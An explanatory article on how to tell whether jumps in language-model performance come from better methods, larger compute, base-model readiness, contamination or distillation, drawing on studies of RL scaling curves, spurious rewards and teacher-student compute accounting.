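*R* is the share of attempts that solve a problem after *C* units of training, and *R*₀ is the share at the start. *A* is the ceiling *R* approaches. *C*mid is the compute at which the run has made half its eventual gain, and *B* sets how steeply *R* climbs. A better recipe can raise *A*, or reach the same ceiling sooner by lowering *C*mid or raising *B*.

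The team, most of whom did the work at Meta, trained a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They kept 1,000 problems out of training and tested the model on them every 100 steps, giving it 16 attempts at each problem. Three runs of the same recipe gave ceilings that varied by at most 0.015, so the team treated differences of less than 0.02 as noise.

In the largest test, the curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour) closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. The curve's ceiling was 0.645, and the run leveled off near 0.65. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, predicted that the same run would eventually solve every problem.

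To find out what each design choice did, the team changed them one at a time.

| Change | Ceiling | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Generating answers continuously instead of in batches | About the same | Much faster |
| More precise arithmetic in the last layer | Rose from 0.52 to 0.61 | Little of the benefit |
| Newer rules for turning rewards into weight changes | Much higher | Slightly faster in the full recipe |
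| Different ways of normalizing rewards | About the same | About the same |
| Up to 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 14,000 | Higher | Slower at first |
| More problems in each training step | Higher | Slower at first |

The arithmetic change shows how a mundane detail can look like a breakthrough. In these runs, some chips generate answers while others update the weights, and rounding makes the two groups calculate slightly different probabilities. Extra precision removes most of the mismatch. It raised the ceiling by 9 points, several times the margin of error, without adding any new idea about learning.

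Khatri and colleagues then combined the best choices into one recipe and removed them one at a time, using 16,000 GPU-hours per run. In these runs, most removals barely changed the ceiling and only slowed training. Even the precise arithmetic made little difference to the 8-billion-weight model, although it still helped a larger one. How much a component helps depends on which others are already present, so a developer who credits 9 points of a jump to one fix needs to say which recipe it was added to.

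Researchers can use the curves to distinguish a better recipe from a longer run. In an invented example, the old recipe has a ceiling of 52% and the new one 61%. Both start at 30%, with *C*mid at 2,000 GPU-hours and *B* equal to 1.

| | 4,000 GPU-hours | 16,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Old recipe | 44.7% | 49.6% |
| New recipe | 50.7% | 57.6% |

Switching from the old recipe and the short run to the new recipe and the long run raises the score by 12.9 points. The longer run alone adds 4.9 points and the new recipe alone adds 6.0. The other 2.0 points appear only when the developer makes both changes.

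This example also shows that effective compute cannot measure every improvement. The old recipe would need 31,000 GPU-hours to reach 50.7%, so the new one is almost 8 times as efficient at that level. No amount of training would take the old recipe to 57.6%, so the efficiency gain there is infinite. A multiple of compute can therefore describe a change that only speeds up training, but not one that raises the ceiling. If a jump takes a model past the old recipe's ceiling, a longer run alone cannot have caused it.

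The conclusion depends on the estimated ceiling, which holds for only one model and one set of training problems. With the same recipe, a larger model outperformed the 8-billion-weight model using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. An apparent improvement in reinforcement learning may therefore come from a stronger base model. Khatri and his colleagues also fitted their curves to scores on problems similar to those in training. Scores on other tests tended to rise too, but in training runs with small batches they sometimes stopped improving while the main curve was still rising.

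Continuous generation is faster largely because it keeps chips from standing idle, so some of its advantage would have disappeared if the team had measured compute in operations instead of GPU-hours.

The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, which most universities could not provide. OpenAI's 100,000-chip cluster for Astra could provide them in about four hours. A leading developer can run such experiments and already has the curves from its own training runs, while outsiders usually see only the final score.

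### Methods whose value grows with scale

In pretraining, some methods help much more in large runs than in small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives the best experimental evidence for this. The evidence came from a failed attempt to account for the estimated 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023.

Gundlach and his colleagues first removed modern features one at a time from a Transformer with 3.6 million weights. Reverting to an older way of encoding word order made it need 1.44 times as much compute, and reverting to an older activation function (the simple calculation inside each unit) made it need 1.17 times as much. Together, the changes they tested made the modern Transformer only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM. They then multiplied this by estimates from other research for things they had not tested: 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, 3 for better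 data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The result was about 76, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

Multiplying the gains from separate ablations of four changes to the Transformer predicts a 3.55-fold gain, but reverting all four at once showed a gain of only 1.33-fold. Modern components are designed to work together, and an old one can do worse in a new system than it did in its original one. Multiplying the published gains of separate improvements will therefore tend to overstate their combined effect.

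The team then trained Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes and fitted

*L* − 1.9 = *k* × *C*^(−*α*),

where *L* is the error in predicting text and 1.9 is the part that no model can remove. The exponent *α*, which sets how fast the error falls as compute grows, was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer. Setting the two errors equal and solving for the LSTM's compute shows that

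efficiency gain ∝ *C*^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ *C*^0.39.

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4. If the exponents were equal, the advantage would be the same at every level of compute. The 2017-style Transformer and the modern one have nearly equal exponents, 0.089 and 0.093, so most of the change in slope came from the switch to the Transformer rather than later refinements.

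Extending the curves to the largest runs of 2023 closes most of the gap. The first version of the paper, from November 2025, accounted for a 6,930-fold gain, which a revised version lowers to 3,360-fold. In the revision, the switch from LSTM to Transformer contributes a factor of 352, "Chinchilla" scaling a factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6. Chinchilla scaling is a rule under which developers put more of their extra compute into training data and less into bigger networks. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to the Transformer accounts for 72% of the total gain.

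Ho and colleagues attributed only about 20% of the gains to the Transformer in their regression, but warned that this might be too low because the design also made it possible to use more compute productively. Their equation assumed that an improvement gave the same multiplicative gain at every size. The experiment could test that assumption because it ran the old design at sizes and dates for which there was no observational data.

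But the total is extrapolated from LSTM runs that used under 10^17 operations, about 100,000 times fewer than the runs whose efficiency the paper explains. Even if the curves are right at 10^16 operations, a 25% error in the gap between their exponents would change the total to 485-fold or 35,860-fold, depending on the direction of the error. The LSTM may also have been open to further tuning, since researchers spent years learning to scale Transformers and almost no time learning to scale LSTMs.

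Epoch AI also objects that the experiments did not test the effect of better data. It points out that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more naturally than scale-dependent methods do. The two explanations are compatible, because better data may make the curve steeper.

Henry Josephson and his team at the University of Chicago had reached a similar view with a simpler test, described in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest article for Epoch AI. Josephson calls methods compute-independent if they already help small models and compute-dependent if they help only with a lot of compute. On a model with 165 million weights, three compute-independent methods together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. He credits compute-dependent methods, mainly the Transformer, with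 savings of 10- to 50-fold or more in large runs, and guesses that they supplied about 99% of the cumulative gain.

The distinction is useful, but the evidence for the labels is weak. The team trained at only one size and classified the methods partly by which published models used them. One of the three compute-independent methods, FlashAttention, makes chips work faster without changing the number of operations. A method's label can also change as people learn more. The Transformer paper counted mixture-of-experts designs as a constant 2-fold gain, while *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites one study's estimate of 7-fold at 10^22 operations and another's of 20-fold at 10^20. The two studies disagree about the size of the gain, but in both it grows with compute.

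Some methods may help less as scale increases. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training data helped small runs but became harmful with enough compute. No one has clearly established how the benefit of reinforcement learning changes with scale. It needs a model that succeeds often enough to earn rewards, so it probably works better on stronger models. But its main benefit may be better performance on tasks unlike those in training, which researchers have no agreed way to measure. Its effect also depends on every earlier stage of training.

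### When "method or scale" has no single answer

A developer can use the same method for years and still get more from it with every larger run. Whether this looks like rapid algorithmic progress or none depends on what the method is compared with. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* illustrates this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that differ only in compute. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to ordinary Transformers, assuming the constant 2-fold gain over the latter.

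The difference is large in the historical data. Using figures from the first version of the paper, Forethought compares a 21,400-fold efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 with growing compute to a 155-fold gain for runs held at 10^18 operations. Efficiency doubles about every 7 months in the first case and about every 13 in the second, and even the 155-fold gain comes almost entirely from the Transformer. Gundlach's later essay, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts progress at fixed data and size at about 1.6-fold a year. On that estimate, two models of the same size released six months apart would differ by a factor of only about 1.3.

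To explain a jump between two recent models, it makes sense to compare the newer model's method with the older one's rather than with the LSTM, which neither developer would have used. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the Transformer brought one very large gain and that other changes to the learning algorithm since 2018 brought perhaps another 10-fold gain. If so, routine improvements of this kind can't easily explain an unusually large jump, though data and reinforcement learning still could.

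If a method helps only in big runs, the method and the compute have a joint effect that can't be divided between them, even with the right reference for comparison. The same is true of reasoning training and longer answers. An experiment can still measure the effect of each change alone and of both together, which is enough for most practical purposes. For example, a rival that can copy the method but can't afford the big run will get only the method's effect alone.

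### What developers could publish

In November 2026, Forethought researcher Tom Davidson proposed a measurement that would let outsiders make this division. He was asking whether AI systems that improve their own software could cause very rapid progress without more chips. If much of the measured gain from better methods depends on growing compute, estimates based on that gain will overstate the chance of such progress.

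In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) guesses that companies compare each new model with the scaling curve of the previous generation's methods. In his invented example, a company trains one model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. According to the 2025 curve, the old methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model. Dividing 10^26 by 3 × 10^25 gives an efficiency gain of about 3.3.

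This figure includes any extra benefit the new methods get from the larger run. To remove it, Davidson asks companies to train a "downscaled" model, using the 2026 methods but only 10^25 operations, and to look up its performance on the 2025 curve. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match it, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5. The two calculations together divide the whole 10-fold rise in effective compute:

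10 ≈ 3 (larger run) × 2.5 (better methods at the old size) × 1.33 (joint effect).

On a logarithmic scale, the larger run accounts for 48% of the rise, better methods for 40% and the joint effect for 12%. The joint effect is small because compute only tripled between the two models. Davidson argues that a small joint effect is typical if companies measure progress every few months, so scale-dependent methods weaken the case for rapid self-improvement only slightly. He asks companies to publish the data so that others can check.

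His argument depends on how companies measure progress, and he says he is guessing about that. If they compare new models with methods from several years earlier, or increase compute 30-fold between generations, the joint effect could be much larger. His numbers also assume a particular curve. A method that does nothing below a certain size would have no effect in the downscaled run, so the joint effect would include its whole contribution.

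The downscaled run can understate how much the new methods help. Engineers choose methods for the size they plan to train, so a recipe built for a large run may need retuning to perform its best at a smaller one. A company with a fixed budget would also look for different methods that suit the size it can afford. Forethought thinks scale-dependence could raise or lower expectations of progress at fixed compute, partly because past results at small scales may be a poor guide to which methods remain to be found at larger ones.

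Davidson and Josephson disagree about how much compute researchers need to discover such methods. Davidson has argued that they can extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson replies that experiments a leading company calls small may use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, far more than most independent researchers have. If Josephson is right, even a perfect comparison of the two finished models will leave out the compute used to find the method.

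Cost is a weaker objection. In Davidson's example, the downscaled model needs a third as much compute as the new one, which is expensive at the frontier. But for each method, a company could get much of the information from three smaller runs using 1%, 3% and 10% of the final run's compute, or 14% in total. It probably has many of these runs already, because developers use small runs to plan large ones. The main obstacle is secrecy, since the results would show competitors which methods are worth copying.

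Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* recounts a November 2026 dispute over Anthropic. METR had studied the company with extensive inside access and found that it was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Critics objected that Anthropic had redacted much of the data and that its spending on compute seemed to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities. The author works at OpenAI, a direct competitor, but the objection is fair, and matched runs of the old and new methods could help answer it.

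OpenAI has since released data closer to what Davidson wants. Zvi reports in *AI #197*, a December 2026 newsletter, that the company shared the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and it avoids many of the problems with benchmark scores, such as different harnesses and longer answers. To divide the improvement between methods and scale, outsiders would also need each model's training compute and at least one run of the newest method at an older model's size.

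## Does the same method work on other model families?

An experiment on one base model shows what a method does for that model, which may be unusual. A generally better training method should also help base models that other developers trained on different data. If it helps only one family, the gain probably comes at least partly from something that family had already learned. Researchers can test this by applying the method to several families, along with a control version that lacks the component thought to cause the gain.

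### Random rewards

Reinforcement learning on mathematics normally rewards a model for right answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced these rewards with much worse ones. They trained ten open models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights from three families, Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama, and OLMo from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. They trained all ten on the same problems with the same algorithm, GRPO. The model writes several answers to each problem, and GRPO makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

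Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The table shows how much it gained in 300 steps.

| What earned a reward | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance alone, half the time | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Training with correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 points, but random rewards produced almost three-quarters of that gain, so correct rewards added only 7.7 points over random ones. Someone who saw only the run with correct rewards would have credited the whole gain to learning from right answers.

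Training with random or incorrect rewards rarely worked on other model families. The Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed level or got worse, although the OLMo models improved a lot with correct rewards. Even Qwen gained little from bad rewards on the 2025 AIME competition, whose questions are newer than its training data. Correct rewards clearly helped more there, while the other rewards changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

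Shao and colleagues traced much of Qwen's gain to its habit of writing Python code in its answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to guess the output. It was right 61% of the time with code and 28% of the time with only words. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 95%. Averaged over the different rewards, 58% of the gain came from problems on which the model switched from words to code.

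The researchers then induced the coding habit without any training, by making each answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python." Qwen's score rose by 15 points, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had no useful coding habit to bring out, fell from 36.8% to 15.2%.

It is less clear how random rewards can push a model in any consistent direction. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO that stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by a set proportion, usually 20%. A token with a probability of 50% reaches that limit at 60%, but one at 85% would reach it at 102%, which is impossible, so tokens the model already strongly favors can keep becoming more likely.

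Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. In their Qwen runs, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and the model often improved without it. They suggest instead that random rewards do less damage to strong models. If *n* of 16 answers are correct, they calculate that random rewards lose on average

*n*(16 − *n*)/16

units of useful signal, which is 4 when 8 answers are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But this is exactly the amount of signal that correct rewards would have supplied, so on average random rewards favor neither right answers nor wrong ones. The formula may help explain why strong models are more stable under random rewards, but it does not explain why they improve.

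### Memorized answers or familiar skills?

Qwen may also have seen MATH-500 during training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word 54.6% of the time and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen completed no problems exactly on LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, so its MATH-500 results are unlikely to come from a general ability to guess how questions end.

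The same team then generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps, which no model could have memorized. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's results. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains that faded on the longer problems, and rewards for wrong answers made performance collapse. The team concluded that contamination had caused the gains on MATH-500.

This experiment cannot fully separate contamination from familiarity, because long calculations with awkward fractions were both new to Qwen and hard for it. Separating them requires a task that a model already does well but has not seen. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) identifies one such task, Operation, a set of puzzles in which the model must apply newly defined mathematical symbols. Neither Qwen nor Llama could complete the truncated puzzles, but both often solved the full puzzles when given several attempts.

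| Model | Test | Signs of memorization | Already good at it | Gain, correct rewards | Gain, random rewards | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | yes | yes | +30.2 | +16.7 | 13.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH-500 | few | no | +6.1 | −5.7 | 11.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Operation | no | yes | +55.2 | +26.4 | 28.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Operation | no | yes | +15.6 | +8.8 | 6.8 |
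| Qwen2.5-7B | Puzzle | no | no | +16.0 | +0.4 | 15.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Puzzle | no | no | +13.6 | −1.2 | 14.8 |

Random rewards improved both families' scores on Operation, so the effect does not require contamination. Llama's 8.8-point gain is only about twice the standard error if the test has 250 questions, as its scores suggest. But the same model also gained 7 to 13 points with four other substitutes for correct rewards, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Some of these gains may come from learning to give answers in the expected format.

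Correct rewards helped both families on all three tests, as a real training method should. The last column shows how much knowing the right answers added. Judged by correct rewards alone, the method looks five times as effective on Qwen as on Llama on MATH-500, but the advantage of correct rewards over random ones is nearly the same for both. Random rewards can do harm, as they did to Llama, so they are not a neutral control. Still, the 2026 ICML version of *Spurious Rewards* sensibly recommends them as a routine check.

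Memory still seems to account for part of Qwen's gain on MATH-500. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen after training it with bad rewards. It had become better at predicting the answers to MATH-500 problems but worse at predicting the full text. They traced the retrieval of answers mainly to layers 18 to 20, and could strengthen or weaken the effect by adjusting particular units in those layers. Llama showed no such pattern. However, they counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward, which would also include any questions it had learned to solve.

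Chen and colleagues found that random rewards also helped QwQ-32B (also from Alibaba) and a version of Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so the effect is not limited to Qwen2.5-Math. The finding is weaker evidence against contamination, because they also report signs that the distilled Llama's base model and teacher were both trained on MATH-500.

A low starting score can exaggerate the gain too. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that a prompt with irrelevant text raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over its default prompt, almost as much as training with random rewards did. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that Qwen's base models scored much lower with the official chat format than without it. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if reinforcement learning improves reasoning, it should at least beat what a better prompt achieves without training. A tester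 should therefore look for the best prompt for each untrained model before crediting the training method.

### One family at different stages of training

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) complicates the claim that random rewards don't work on OLMo. The team used copies of OLMo-2-7B that its developers had saved during training. The copies had the same design and size but had learned from different amounts and kinds of text. The team gave each copy the same reinforcement learning on newly generated arithmetic word problems, so contamination could not explain the results.

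| Stage of training | Starting score | Average gain, correct rewards | Average gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining | near zero | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| End of main pretraining | 2.5% | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| Soon after the switch to selected, task-focused data | 13.5% | large | 26.8 |

Early on, even correct rewards did almost nothing. By the end of main pretraining they worked very well, and shortly after the change of data, random rewards sometimes worked too. The random-reward result was unstable. Only four of the eight runs produced large gains, and the average gain exceeded 10 points at only three of the twelve copies from that final stage. Random rewards would be a poor training method, but the experiment shows that the same family can fail one version of the test and pass another.

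The proportion of correct answers does not explain the difference. Mao and colleagues trained two copies, one from just before the change of data and one from just after, on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the later copy had written the answers, the earlier copy gained 2.9 points on average and the later copy gained 13.7. Something in the later copy's weights must therefore have made the same training more useful.

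A base model's score may not reveal this readiness. Two copies of OLMo both started at 3.5% accuracy, but their best runs with correct rewards reached 8.5% and 55%. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) reach the compatible conclusion that reinforcement learning succeeds only if the base model already produces the desired behavior often enough for training to reinforce it.

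A developer can therefore improve its pretraining data, see no rise in the base model's score, and get a big jump after the usual reinforcement learning. The jump would seem to come from reinforcement learning, though neither its method nor its compute had changed. To find the cause, the developer would have to apply the old reinforcement learning to both the old and new base models.

### Comparing families from outside

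Outsiders can't retrain a closed model with a rival's method, but they can compare the scores of finished models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, built a scaling law from about 100 public models without training any new ones. The approach assumes that a few underlying capabilities determine the scores on many benchmarks, and that families differ only in how efficiently they turn training compute into those capabilities. With a single capability *S*, the relationship for family *f* is

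*S* = *a*_f + *b*_f log₁₀ *C*,

where *C* is training compute. As in the ECI, an S-shaped curve then converts *S* into a score on each benchmark. Ruan and colleagues found that simpler benchmarks could predict how well models such as GPT-4 would perform as agents.

The step from capability to benchmark scores doesn't require knowing a model's compute, so it is useful for closed models. But if a new model's scores all rise together, the analyst needs to know its compute, *C*, to tell whether the cause was a larger run or better data or a better method.

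Later work has helped explain the differences between families. Mertens and colleagues used the same kind of curve and added terms for release period and developer. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that some apparent differences come from how much the models had trained on similar tasks. On MMLU and GSM8K, Qwen 1.5 looked much more efficient than Llama 2, while the Pythia models did no better than guessing at any size. After the team gave all three families the same training on each task, they followed almost the same curve. Qwen's apparent advantage came mostly from more training on that kind of question, rather than a better way of turning compute into ability.

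The OLMo results show another limit of observational scaling laws. Such a law describes models as they are, so it would treat the two copies that scored 3.5% as nearly equal on that task and would not predict that reinforcement learning could raise one of them to 55%.

### When a rival matches the jump

If another company reproduces a jump, it has in effect tested the method on a different model family. OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024. Alibaba's Qwen team announced a preview of its reasoning model QwQ that November. DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, which was 130 days after o1-preview, and R1 roughly matched o1.

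This is too little time to plan, build and use a much larger computing cluster. DeepSeek also started from its own base model and used less training compute than OpenAI. The quick match therefore supports the view that o1's jump came mainly from a method that others could find or infer and then use without matching OpenAI's scale. A company with fewer chips should not have been able to repeat the jump so soon if it had depended on an exceptionally large run.

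The timing alone does not show that DeepSeek used OpenAI's method, since different methods can produce similar scores. Three other explanations could also account for the speed.

DeepSeek may already have been working toward a similar method before o1-preview came out in September 2024, since its researchers had described GRPO that February. If so, the 130 days understate how long it takes to develop such a method from scratch, but they are still evidence that the method did not require OpenAI's scale.

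Rivals could have learned about the method from employees who changed jobs or talked to one another, and from OpenAI's public statement that it trained o1 to reason with reinforcement learning. Just knowing that an approach works saves a rival many failed experiments. This would make the method easier to copy than to discover, so the next method might spread more slowly if its developer revealed less.

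The inference would be weakened most if DeepSeek trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models, because R1's score would then partly reflect abilities learned from those models. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, which made direct copying harder, but o1's visible answers could still have been useful. DeepSeek reported that a smaller model gained more from training on R1's outputs than from direct reinforcement learning.

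One way to test the distillation explanation is to apply the published method to a base model older than o1. Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, so its original training data cannot include o1's answers. In *Mirage or Method?*, reinforcement learning with correct rewards still raised the model's MATH-500 score by 6.1 points and its Puzzle score by 13.6, so the method works without o1's outputs. But these gains are small compared with o1's, and an experiment on an 8-billion-weight model cannot show whether DeepSeek needed help to reach o1's level.

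If rivals fail to match a jump for a year, the reason is harder to identify. The leader may have used far more compute, but the rivals may also lack the right data, have other goals, or have base models that are not ready for the method. Early copies of OLMo gained almost nothing from reinforcement learning that later worked very well. A company with a base model at that early stage could know the whole method and still conclude that it didn't work.

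### Different sizes in the same family

Comparisons between model families mix the effect of compute with differences in data, network design, post-training, developer skill and training aimed at the test. Within one family, a developer often trains several sizes with the same recipe, which removes many of these differences. All sizes of Pythia, for example, were trained on the same collection of text. A line through their scores therefore shows fairly directly what additional compute contributes.

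If a developer releases both small and large models in each generation, the small ones can serve as the "downscaled" runs that Davidson asks companies to publish. Suppose three models in the old generation scored 40, 48 and 56 points on a capability scale with 1, 10 and 100 units of training compute, a gain of 8 points for each tenfold increase. The new generation has a small model and a large one.

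| New model | Compute | Old recipe's predicted score | Actual score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 | 48.0 | 55.0 | 7.0 |
| Large | 300 | 59.8 | 70.0 | 10.2 |

The best score has risen by 14 points, from 56 to 70. Tripling the compute with the old recipe accounts for 3.8 of those points, and using the new recipe at the small size accounts for 7.0. The remaining 3.2 appear only when the new recipe is used at the large size, which is consistent with its benefit growing with scale.

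Distillation can distort this calculation. Developers often train a small model on the outputs of a larger one in the same family, and the new small model's 7-point advantage would then include gains from distillation that the old small model may not have had. A better test would use a small model that the developer trained with the new recipe but without distillation. However, companies seldom say which of their small models were trained this way.

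Models from the same company may not share a training recipe either. On the hardest questions in the MATH benchmark, Mertens and colleagues found a 186-fold difference in compute efficiency between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles, even after allowing for developer, release period and compute. The difference on MMLU-Pro was only 41-fold, perhaps because some models received special training in mathematics. Comparisons such as Claude Opus 4.7 against Claude Mythos Preview are also uncertain, because outsiders don't know how much of the recipe the two models share.

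Matching model sizes, even exactly, cannot replace a test on other families. Shao and colleagues found that models within a family tended to respond similarly to bad rewards, probably because they had learned from similar data. A researcher who tried random rewards on both Qwen2.5-Math models would have seen gains at 1.5 billion weights and larger gains at 7 billion, and might have concluded that the method was sound and improved with scale.

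## Could the model have learned from a stronger one?

A small model can do much better than an older one of the same size because its developer trained it on a stronger model's outputs. Its training run may be no larger than the older model's and may use no new learning rule. An analyst who looks only at the small model's own training will see a big gain from little compute and probably credit a better algorithm.

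### How a student learns from a teacher

One form of distillation uses the teacher's probabilities. At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. In ordinary pretraining, the text supplies a single right answer, so after "The capital of Australia is" the student learns only that the next word was "Canberra". A teacher might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 7% and Melbourne 2%, and the student can then also learn which wrong answers are plausible. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

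loss = −Σ *p*_T(*a*) log *p*_S(*a*),

where *p*_T(*a*) and *p*_S(*a*) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token *a*, and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are equal.

Companies that sell closed models usually don't release most of these probabilities, so other developers train on the teacher's written answers. They collect questions, have the teacher answer them, throw out the answers that fail a check, and train the student to predict the remaining text token by token. If the answers include the teacher's reasoning, the student learns to reason in a similar way. Companies hide their models' full reasoning from users partly to prevent this.

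On hard problems, a model can learn much more from a written solution than from a reward. Suppose a model solves a problem 1% of the time and makes 16 attempts at it during reinforcement learning. There is about an 85% chance that all 16 fail. When that happens, GRPO, which reinforces answers with above-average rewards, has nothing to reinforce. A stronger model's solution to the same problem still gives the weaker model thousands of tokens to imitate.

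### The same base model, with and without a teacher

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, compared the two approaches on Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from Alibaba with 32 billion weights. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science problems, and another on 800,000 samples generated with R1, without reinforcement learning.

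| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distilled from R1 | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% |

AIME has only 30 questions, but the distilled model also won on the other three tests, so luck is an unlikely explanation. It scored below its teacher on all four. The team expected that reinforcement learning after distillation could raise the scores substantially.

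The student's training was very cheap compared with the teacher's. If the samples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them took about

6 × 32 billion × 4 billion ≈ 8 × 10^20 operations.

R1's base model uses 37 billion weights per token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly 4,000 times as many. That figure excludes R1's reinforcement learning.

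R1's reasoning came from reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning is the weaker method. R1-Zero, an earlier version that DeepSeek trained with no worked examples, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning produced the reasoning in a very large model, and distillation then passed much of it to a small one. The small model's jump therefore depended on both the method and the scale of its teacher's training.

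### Whose compute counts?

Mertens and colleagues list teacher models among the things that can make a developer efficient, and they don't count the teacher's compute. A company with a good teacher will therefore seem to have better algorithms.

A fuller account has three parts. Using the rule of two operations per weight to run a model and six to train it, the total is roughly

6*N*_S*D*_S + 2*N*_T*D*_S + 6*N*_T*D*_T.

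*N*_S and *N*_T are the numbers of weights in the student and the teacher, and *D*_S and *D*_T are the numbers of tokens each was trained on. The three terms are the compute used to train the student, to generate the student's training data with the teacher, and to train the teacher. If the teacher writes several answers and the developer keeps only one, the middle term is larger because generating the discarded answers also takes compute.

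Suppose a company trains a student with 10^24 operations. The teacher took 10^26 operations to train, and the company uses it to teach ten such students. Generating the teacher's answers takes 10^23 operations per student. Without a teacher, the company's older method would have needed 2 × 10^25 operations to reach the student's score. The last column converts the apparent efficiency into points on a capability scale, assuming that ten times more compute adds 8 points.

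| What the analyst counts | Operations | Apparent efficiency | Apparent gain from methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's training | 1.0 × 10^24 | 20 times | +10.4 points |
| Also the teacher's answers | 1.1 × 10^24 | 18 times | +10.1 points |
| Also a tenth of the teacher's training | 1.11 × 10^25 | 1.8 times | +2.0 points |
| Also all of the teacher's training | 1.01 × 10^26 | 0.2 times | −5.6 points |

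The same student looks like a 20-fold algorithmic advance or a fivefold step backward, depending on whether the teacher's compute is counted. Dividing that compute equally among the students is also a convention. With five students instead of ten, each would account for 2.11 × 10^25 operations, slightly more than ordinary training requires, while with six, each would account for less than ordinary training.

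Whether to count the compute used to train the teacher depends on the question, as it does with compute used in failed experiments. A forecast of how soon a competitor could build a similar small model should leave out that compute if the competitor already has access to a suitable teacher.

### When distillation beats ordinary training

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), most of them at Apple, measured when distillation is worth the compute it takes. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights on English web text, and the students learned only from the teachers' probabilities. They then fitted a formula for the student's error in predicting text, and its predictions were typically within about 1% of the measured errors.

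If the teacher already exists, or the developer will also use it for other purposes, distillation produces a better student than ordinary training up to a certain amount of compute. That threshold is higher for larger students. Beyond it, ordinary training catches up, because a student with enough data can learn as much from the text directly as its size allows. If the developer has to train a teacher for a single student and counts all the compute the teacher requires, ordinary training gives the lower error at every compute budget tested.

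Busbridge and colleagues found that, past a certain point, students got worse as their teachers improved, because they could no longer match the teachers' predictions closely. They call this the capacity gap, and found that it depends on how well each model can learn and not only on their relative sizes. The teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's own prediction error, so two teachers with the same error were equally useful, even if one had taken more compute to train.

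These results apply to pretraining, and the formula predicts errors on ordinary text. It can't be applied directly to R1's students, which had already finished pretraining and learned from long written solutions. Those solutions were useful because they showed how to work through a problem, which ordinary web text seldom does in full. Still, the rule about existing teachers explains why distillation is attractive to a company that wants to catch up, since another company has already paid to train the teacher.

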